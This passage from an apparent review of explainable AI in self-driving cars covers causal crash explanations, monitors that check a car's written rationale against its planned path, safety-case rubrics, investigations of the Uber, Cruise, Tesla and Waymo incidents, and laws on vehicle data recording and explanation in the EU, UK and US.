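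None of the driving studies described here tested whether engineers who had explanations found more faults, or found them faster, than engineers who did not. The CW-Net study came closest, but it tested what Motional's drivers and engineers believed about odd behaviour and did not ask them to find or repair a fault in the software.

Shaw and colleagues describe research by Parnin and Orso in which tools that rank lines of ordinary computer code by how likely they are to be faulty did not always shorten repairs. This was partly because programmers did not work in the way the tools were designed for. Once a fault is found, it must still be repaired, and in a study of self-driving software that the review covers, the average repair changed 104 lines of code.

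A trial of whether explanations help engineers find faults would be fairly simple to design. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers plant a known fault in a model and give one group explanations and another only the model's predictions. For a self-driving car, both groups should also have logs, replay and a simulator, since engineers already use these. Some of the cars should have no planted fault, to measure how often engineers look for a fault that isn't there because of an explanation.

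### Sufficient and necessary causes of a crash

Engineers can also get explanations directly from repeated simulations. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, remove obstacles from a scene in which a simulated car crashed and run it again. They distinguish between two kinds of explanation:

- A **sufficient explanation** is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when everything else is gone.
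- A **necessary explanation** is a smallest set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash.

To put this in symbols, let $V$ be all the obstacles in the scene, and let $C(X) = 1$ if the car has the same crash when only the obstacles in $X$ are present, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$X \text{ is sufficient if } C(X) = 1, \qquad X \text{ is necessary if } C(V \setminus X) = 0,$$

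provided that no smaller part of $X$ passes the same test.

In a hypothetical case, a car swerves and hits a bollard. The scene contains a traffic cone and a parked van, and either alone is enough to make the car swerve.

| Obstacles present | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| Cone, van and bollard (the original scene) | Yes |
| Cone and bollard | Yes |
| Van and bollard | Yes |
| Cone and van | No |
| Any one of them alone | No |

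The crash has two sufficient explanations: the cone with the bollard, and the van with the bollard. An engineer who found only the first might expect the car to be safe without the cone, but the van would still make it swerve. One necessary explanation is the bollard alone, which is obvious and not very helpful. The other is the cone and van together. Engineers can use a sufficient explanation to create more crashes of the same kind for testing, and a necessary one to find out what would have to change to prevent the crash.

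Checking every combination of obstacles soon becomes impractical, since 19 obstacles have more than 500,000 combinations. Yaacov and colleagues therefore try 50 random removals. They score each obstacle by the size of the smallest set that included it and whose removal prevented the crash. If that set contains two obstacles, the score is one half. They then remove obstacles in order of score until the crash no longer happens, and put back any whose removal made no difference.

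The researchers tested this search on crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles in two driving simulators, treating the obstacle that the car hit as fixed. It needed between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. In every setting, it needed fewer runs than a search in order of size, although on some tracks the difference was small.

The researchers also used necessary explanations to find similar scenes in which the car did not crash. Given 400 runs, their method found scenes closer to the original than those found by DeCaF, an earlier method, in 74 of 75 settings. In the simpler simulator, both their method and random search always found a scene without the crash. In the harder simulator, their method succeeded more often than both alternatives, though not every time.

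These explanations are reliable about the simulated car because each comes from an intervention. They identify what in the scene triggered the crash but not the software fault, so an engineer who learns that the cone and van matter still has to find out why the planner swerves into a bollard. The obstacles are also stationary, and Shaw and colleagues warn that removing a moving vehicle can change how others move, creating a different situation from the one the engineer meant to test.

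### Checking the rationale against the path

When a car writes a rationale while it drives, a monitor can also catch faults by checking whether the planned path does what the text describes. *Drive the Thoughts* tests such monitors on output from Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators first judged 150 rationales and found 50 of them unreliable, usually because they described something that was not in the scene. The paper tests the monitors only on the other 100, and in 26 of these the path did not match the text.

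The best monitors give a separate AI model the rationale, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. Without the lane position, a correct path can look wrong. In one case, the rationale was to nudge left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial direction because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Bends like this one probably account for some of the left-right mismatches that Manalu and colleagues counted.

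| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 (35%) | 13 (18%) | 0.002 seconds |
| Lane-aware, with Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 (81%) | 4 (5%) | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 (81%) | 7 (9%) | 3.75 seconds |
| Lane-aware, with Qwen3.5-4B | 23 (88%) | 16 (22%) | 30.5 seconds |
| Lane-aware, with Jev 1.14 | 23 (88%) | 22 (30%) | 0.10 seconds |

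Alpamayo makes a new plan about every tenth of a second. Of the lane-aware monitors that the researchers timed, only the one using Jev could roughly keep up, and it had the most false alarms. Even the most accurate monitor raised four false alarms per 100 plans, which would be about 1,440 an hour at ten plans a second. The real number of separate alarms would be lower, because consecutive plans overlap and the researchers chose unusually varied scenes. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of the Qwen monitor's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but the monitor then caught only 60% of mismatches.

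Annotators judged 27% of the mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. Each of the four lane-aware monitors flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched their rationales, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed them. Two simpler safety monitors that did not use the text flagged at most four of the nine unsafe paths.

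For now, the monitors look more useful for choosing recordings for engineers to review than for making a car brake, because an engineer can tolerate false alarms and wait 30 seconds for a result. On the road, the car would also have to detect the unreliable third of the rationales by itself, which people did in this study.

### What a safety case can accept

Before a company puts a vehicle on the road, it may have to argue that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use, such as carrying passengers in one district in dry weather. A safety case is a structured version of that argument, with evidence for each claim. For the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians, the evidence might be thousands of simulated crossings and a set of track tests. Explanations could support further claims, such as that the car brakes because of the pedestrian and not the dashboard light.

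Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, ask which kinds of explanation can support such claims. The researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, derived 19 criteria from three international standards for vehicle safety and a University of York guide to machine-learning safety. They grouped the criteria into seven stages of a vehicle's life, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. They then scored six kinds of explanation on whether their form could meet each criterion, regardless of how well they were done.

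One criterion for identifying hazards requires a directed chain of cause and effect from a condition, such as glare, to dangerous behaviour. A structural causal model meets this criterion because it links causes to effects with arrows and estimates the effect of changing a cause. A list of Shapley values does not, because it ranks features without connecting them. For example, it could rank the brake light first without showing whether the light causes braking or braking causes the light.

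| Kind of explanation | Criteria passed | Partly passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written rationale | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Each pass earns two points and each partial pass earns one. For every stage, the researchers compare the best causal method (a structural causal model or causal tracing) with the best of the other four:

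$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best other score}}{\text{highest possible score}}$$

Under the rubric, a stage requires a causal method if the difference in scores is at least 30%. For identifying hazards, a structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 and the best alternative, a counterfactual, scores 3, so the difference is 5/8, or 62.5%. The difference is 50% for managing training data and for investigating incidents. Heat maps, Shapley values and written rationales are not acceptable as the main evidence at those three stages. Shapley values are acceptable for setting safety requirements and for verification, heat maps for verification only, and rationales for monitoring the car as it drives.

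The rubric depends on how the researchers who wrote it read the standards. Where a standard calls for a cause-and-effect analysis, they take it to require evidence about interventions, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves, but they plan to have outside experts repeat it and promise to downgrade any verdict those experts dispute.

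A more serious problem is that an explanation can have the right form and still be wrong. A structural causal model with its arrows in the wrong places would get the same score as a correct one. In their own trial, the researchers took 1,996 driving clips and degraded the images in seven ways, including fog, rain and changes in brightness. The structural causal model they fitted to the results linked only three of the seven to changes in the planned path, although comparing the paths before and after showed that all seven had an effect. When the researchers tried to identify the type of degradation from its effects on the car, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have scored by always guessing the most common type.

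In one clip, a brightness change moved the planned path by more than 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. Shapley values ranked the brightness change eighth among the possible causes, the causal model's diagnosis identified a symptom instead of the cause, and the written rationale did not change. A company could have submitted an acceptable kind of explanation for this failure and still misled the people reading its safety case.

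The rubric is therefore more useful for ruling out weak evidence than for approving strong evidence. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method can still help people screen for problems even when they reject it as the main evidence. In the case of the brake-light fault, a heat map could lead the engineer to the dashboard, but the safety case would need the results from the edited recordings and from driving tests after the repair.

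## What crash investigators needed to know

Anyone trying to hold a company or person responsible for a crash needs to know what the vehicle did, why its software made it do that, and why the organisation behind the vehicle allowed it. If a car hits a cyclist, investigators might find that it did not brake, that its planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists, and that managers approved the car without testing how it responded to them.

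| Question | Evidence that usually answers it | What the vehicle's explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| What did the vehicle do? | Video, speed and pedal records, witnesses | Little |
| Why did the software choose it? | Logs, replay, design documents | Possibly a lot, if the explanation is faithful |
| Why did the organisation allow it? | Interviews, internal messages, test and training records | At most a hint about where to look |

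As far as the published accounts show, nobody used explainable AI to investigate the cases below. These cases can still illustrate where an explanation would have helped and who held the records that investigators relied on instead.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software kept relabelling

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away, and tracked her until the crash, but never classified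 her as a pedestrian. The system's log records how its classification of her changed.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
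| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object or as traffic following its lane. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

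The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre, to avoid reacting to false alarms. By the end of the pause, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the NTSB's earlier findings, which put recognition at 1.3 seconds before impact. According to that summary, Uber disabled emergency braking to reduce erratic driving.

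The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had begun braking hard 1.2 seconds earlier, it would have hit her at about 25 mph. This is a rough calculation that assumes a quarter-second delay, then a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

Investigators could answer the second question well from the log because Uber's system was modular and recorded a label and a prediction at each step. An explanation in the cabin would have added nothing to the log and might have misled them. "Bicycle in the next lane" would have accurately described the system's output 2.5 seconds before impact, but it would have left out that the system had just discarded the woman's earlier positions. A heat map would probably have highlighted her, and investigators could have taken that as a sign that the software was working.

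The third question needed other evidence. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing closely enough.

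Investigators could not have learned most of this from any record of the software's reasoning. The findings had little influence on who was punished. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

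### San Francisco, 2023: a side collision that was not one

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. She was seriously injured but survived.

The car moved because it had misjudged the collision. According to Fortune (2024), it had labelled the event a side collision and begun to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent identified three errors behind this. The car failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of it had hit her and about its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

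A faithful explanation at that moment would have been something like "Pulling over after a side collision." This would have given the real reason for the movement but misdescribed the crash. It could have helped a remote employee who was also watching the video and had time to stop the car. It would have told Exponent's engineers little, because they could work from the car's records afterwards. Fortune reports that the internal investigation could not establish what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. A recording of the team's screens would have helped more with that question than any explanation of the car's decisions.

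The case became a scandal because of what Cruise told regulators. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise said one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. It then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its conduct. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents.

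The lawyers found that Cruise had tried to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but the regulators received only part of it because of connection problems, according to Electrek. Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging aloud because they had planned to rely on the video. The lawyers found failures of judgment and internal process and a poor relationship with officials, but no intentional deceit (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

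This review answered the third question far more fully than any vehicle could, but the company under investigation had paid for it. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, so readers cannot tell what the parent company knew or wanted. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission made sure regulators received the report by ordering Cruise to attach a copy to its settlement proposal (Cruise, 2024).

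Cruise paid about $2.1 million in official penalties: $112,500 to the commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties were for withholding or misreporting information, not for the driving itself. Cruise's chief executive also resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

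### Key Largo, 2019: data the victims could not get

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

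Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla and spent years trying to get the data that the car's Autopilot computer had recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla said it could not find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered it from a copy of the computer's memory, along with evidence that the car had sent the same data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found its own copy. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

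The recovered data helped both sides. The plaintiffs used it to argue that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead but neither braked nor gave an adequate warning. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that he alone was to blame.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jurors awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

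Tesla has appealed, and business groups and three states backed it in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard safety features, and lists the appeal as pending.

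The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold a system that drivers could use on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged them to expect too much of it. Their case rested mainly on the third question, so they did not have to show which part of a neural network had failed. A written explanation of why Autopilot did not act might have strengthened their case, but if the car had stored that explanation with the rest of the crash data, the plaintiffs would have had just as much trouble getting it.

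### Austin, 2026: the right question and the wrong answer

Two federal agencies have investigated how Waymo's driverless cars behave around school buses, which makes this the best-documented driverless case of 2026. Nobody was hurt in the main incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives the following sequence for the morning of 12 January in Austin, Texas:

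1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it.
3. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. The agent replied "No".
5. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally during the same stop. The bus had its own external cameras, so Waymo did not hold all of the evidence.

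The logged question partly explains the car's behavior because it shows what the car was uncertain about. Together with the reply, it strongly suggests why the car drove on. If the car had also generated an explanation, a faithful one might have been "Proceeding because remote assistance reported no active signals." Investigators would still need to know why the remote agent answered wrongly, and why Waymo let one wrong answer release a car that had already stopped correctly. The agent may have had a poor picture, too little time or too little training. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

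Similar incidents the previous autumn had a different cause, a software problem that Waymo described to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

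An explanation such as "Moving to avoid blocking the school bus" would probably have shown Waymo's engineers where to start looking. The company's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, but its engineers identified the behaviour only in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo finished updating its 3,067 affected cars on 17 November, and by then it knew of 12 traffic citations.

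However, identifying this cause did not end the violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. The January incident suggests that the violations may have continued because a car could pass a bus for more than one reason. Waymo's filing is the company's own account of its software, and NHTSA has not yet published findings that confirm it.

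On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between queuing cars near an elementary school. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses video from the school and the car to establish that the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and that it braked. The video cannot show whether the planner had factored in the risk of a child stepping out from between the cars when it set that speed. A faithful record of the risks included in the planner's calculations could show this, and Omeiza and colleagues wanted the same kind of information in the hypothetical Molly case.

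### What a recorder keeps when one network drives

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of basic measurements around a crash, such as speed, braking and accelerator position. These are often enough to establish what happened. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). Data from the car showed that he had engaged the software but then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed (NTSB, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026). The data do not explain why he pressed the pedal.

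Tesla was also the first to make the data public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company's head of AI posted the pedal reading and a speed of 73 mph on social media three days after the crash. The NTSB published its preliminary findings more than three weeks later. The two accounts agree in this case, but a company that can read the data before anyone else can also choose which parts to publish.

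Self-driving cars store much more than an event data recorder does. The NTSB built its timeline of the Tempe crash from a modular system's log of detections and predictions. With an end-to-end network, a recorder can save the input camera images, the output path and the unlabelled numbers computed in between, but none of these records includes an entry such as "bicycle".

If an end-to-end car had hit the woman in Tempe, investigators would have known that she was visible to the sensors and that the planned path ran straight through her position. They would not have known whether the network failed to detect her, detected her but predicted that she would stop, or detected her but gave her too little weight in planning the path. Each fault would need a different repair and raise different questions about the company's testing.

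To tell them apart, investigators would have to rerun the network with parts of the scene changed, using causal methods like those engineers use to trace faults. They would need the exact version of the network that was driving, the full sensor data from before the crash, and any random seed that affected the path. The company holds all of these, and it may replace the software within weeks. If the recorder saved only the final path and a compressed video, investigators could not rerun the network properly.

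Some end-to-end systems also list detected objects for a display, or write a rationale. Both are worth saving as leads, but they may not reflect how the network planned the path, so investigators would have to rerun the network to check them.

### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The device would continuously record what the machine senses and does, and relevant information about its internal state. Winfield and Jirotka argue that these records are essential to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who is responsible. They also argue that, as in aviation, there must be an investigation process with people who have the skill and authority to use the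 data.

Much of this is already feasible for a modular car, since Uber's test vehicle recorded its changing labels a year after the proposal appeared. The main benefit would come from a common format and guaranteed access, which would have spared the plaintiffs in the Benavides case years of effort. For an end-to-end car, the hard part is deciding which internal state is relevant, because the network has no named intermediate decisions. A standard could require the car to save everything needed for an exact rerun, which may be more useful than saving reasons.

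The ethical black box has had little testing. Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues have since described mock investigations of staged accidents, in which volunteers play witnesses and investigators, but these involve robots that assist or accompany people, not cars. No published study seems to have given professional crash investigators the same self-driving crash with and without an ethical black box and compared how often they found the true cause.

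## What the law requires and whom people blame

Surveys of explainable driving often treat explanations as already required by law. Omeiza and colleagues, for example, cite a "right to explanation" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and argue that self-driving vehicles should not be exempt from it. But they concede that the rules written for automated vehicles do not directly address explainability.

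After a self-driving car hits a cyclist, a law could require the company to keep a record of what the car did, report the crash to officials, or say why the car did not brake. Only the last of these is an explanation, and none of the laws below clearly requires a vehicle to produce one for its driving. California's officials can, however, require a company to state what caused a particular incident.

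### The GDPR's right to an explanation

The GDPR governs personal data. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in Recital 71, which guides courts but does not bind them.

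In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified what the right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about someone who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The GDPR therefore gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions.

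It is unclear whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers a car's failure to brake. Camera images of a cyclist are personal data only if somebody could identify the cyclist from them, and a court would also have to treat the car's choice of path as a decision about that person. Omeiza and colleagues base their argument on different data, such as a passenger's location and usual routes. Collecting these data brings a company under the GDPR, but they don't determine when the car brakes. The right would apply more clearly if a robotaxi company's software used a passenger's travel history to ban them from the service.

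### Why the AI Act barely reaches cars

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* summarises it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations from deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and involve the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring.

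The entry closest to driving is point 2 of that annex, which includes safety components used to manage road traffic. *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision making* excludes point 2 from the right to explanation. AlgoSoc adds that this right applies only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

High-risk AI in cars approved for sale in the EU is exempt from almost all of the EU AI Act. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's vehicle-approval laws. In 2026, lawmakers moved machinery into the same section to spare manufacturers from meeting two overlapping sets of rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

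The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include automatic logging and enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output, so vehicle law could still require more interpretable driving software, but no date is set for that. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports new start dates of December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for products in Section A of Annex I, but cars are not in that section.

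### Recorders and safety cases in EU and UN rules

The EU approves the driving systems of fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer documents the design and safety analysis, and the approval authority audits the company's safety management and tests the vehicle. Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events. The vehicle must also record events such as emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. The regulation does not require a reason for each manoeuvre.

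UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It contains the UN's requirements for data storage in automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The car records when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision.

Regulation 157 requires a reason for some log entries, but the car selects it from a fixed list. A takeover request might be due to a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. An investigator could use the log to establish who was driving and why the car requested a takeover, but not why the software failed to recognise a stopped lorry.

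The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies it as UN Regulation 185, which covers vehicles from passenger cars to buses and lorries. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so this one cannot take effect before late December 2026.

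UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor and report on their vehicles' performance, and fit the vehicles with data storage. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring. A company could include explanations in its safety case, but these summaries mention no duty to explain a vehicle's individual decisions.

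The recording rules may matter more to investigators. An amendment to a draft companion UN regulation, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would require cars to save images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That window would have covered the whole time Uber's system was tracking the pedestrian in Tempe.

### A responsible company in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. A journey with no responsible person in the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. A person who has handed over control to an authorised system is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives.

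The Act lets ministers require these companies to collect and share information, and lets officials question them when investigating whether they have complied. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt. Such a law would suit the Cruise case, where the penalties were for misreporting.

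The Act also provides for statutory inspectors, who investigate incidents to reduce future risk and do not assign blame. They can obtain evidence and question people, so a company may have to explain a particular crash, but the Act does not require the vehicle to generate the explanation. The government plans to have the scheme fully running in the second half of 2027.

### Crash reports in the United States

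NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. They must report within five days if somebody dies or is taken to hospital, if an airbag inflates, or if a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For systems at Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, and companies must report many less serious crashes monthly. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

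The form includes a written narrative, where a company could explain why its car acted as it did. But the narrative is one of only three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, so the public may never see the explanation.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says the agency will keep it unchanged while planning a permanent regulation. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. Under the order, a crash must involve a physical impact, so companies do not have to report a driverless car that illegally passes a school bus without touching anything.

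On 28 April 2026, California approved stricter rules for autonomous vehicles, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the country. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The department can also ask for the braking and steering commands and camera footage that shows which objects the software was tracking.

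Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

The department can then require the company to describe an incident, including "all contributing factors that led to or caused the incident". It can suspend the company's permit for failing to respond or for giving misleading information. The company must therefore explain a single event, but it owes that explanation to officials, not to the passenger or the injured cyclist. Engineers could find the causes by checking logs and replaying the incident, without explainable AI. The rules do not specify how detailed the explanation must be. An official might accept "The software misclassified the cyclist" without learning why the software did so.

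| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Record | Report | Reason for one driving decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | No crash recorder | No crash report | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Does not reach approved cars | No | No | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Yes | Yes | Only a category for some events |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Yes | Yes | None in published summaries |
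| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Not fully in force | Can be required | Can be required | Investigators can ask the company |
| US federal crash reporting | In force | No | Yes | No, though a narrative may include one |
| California's rules | In force, with some parts phased in | Yes | Yes | Company must give contributing factors if asked |

### Proving a defect without explaining the software

Somebody injured by a self-driving car may not have to prove anything about its software. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries caused by its operation, even if the keeper was not at fault. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer and the manufacturer argue about the software later, when the insurer tries to recover its money.

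A claim against the manufacturer is harder. In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under product liability, they don't have to prove a lack of care, but they still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. An injured cyclist can show the damage with medical records, but only the manufacturer can easily inspect the car's planning software for a defect.

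The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is meant to reduce this imbalance. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cars already on the road stay under the 1985 directive, which has no similar rules on evidence. A car is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a new self-driving car turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist, who sues the manufacturer:

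1. The cyclist presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as medical records and a video of the turn.
2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also does so if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
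4. If the manufacturer does disclose the evidence but the case is still excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of its technical complexity, the cyclist can ask for a different presumption. The cyclist has to show that a defect is likely, that it likely caused the injury, or both, depending on what the court is being asked to presume.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

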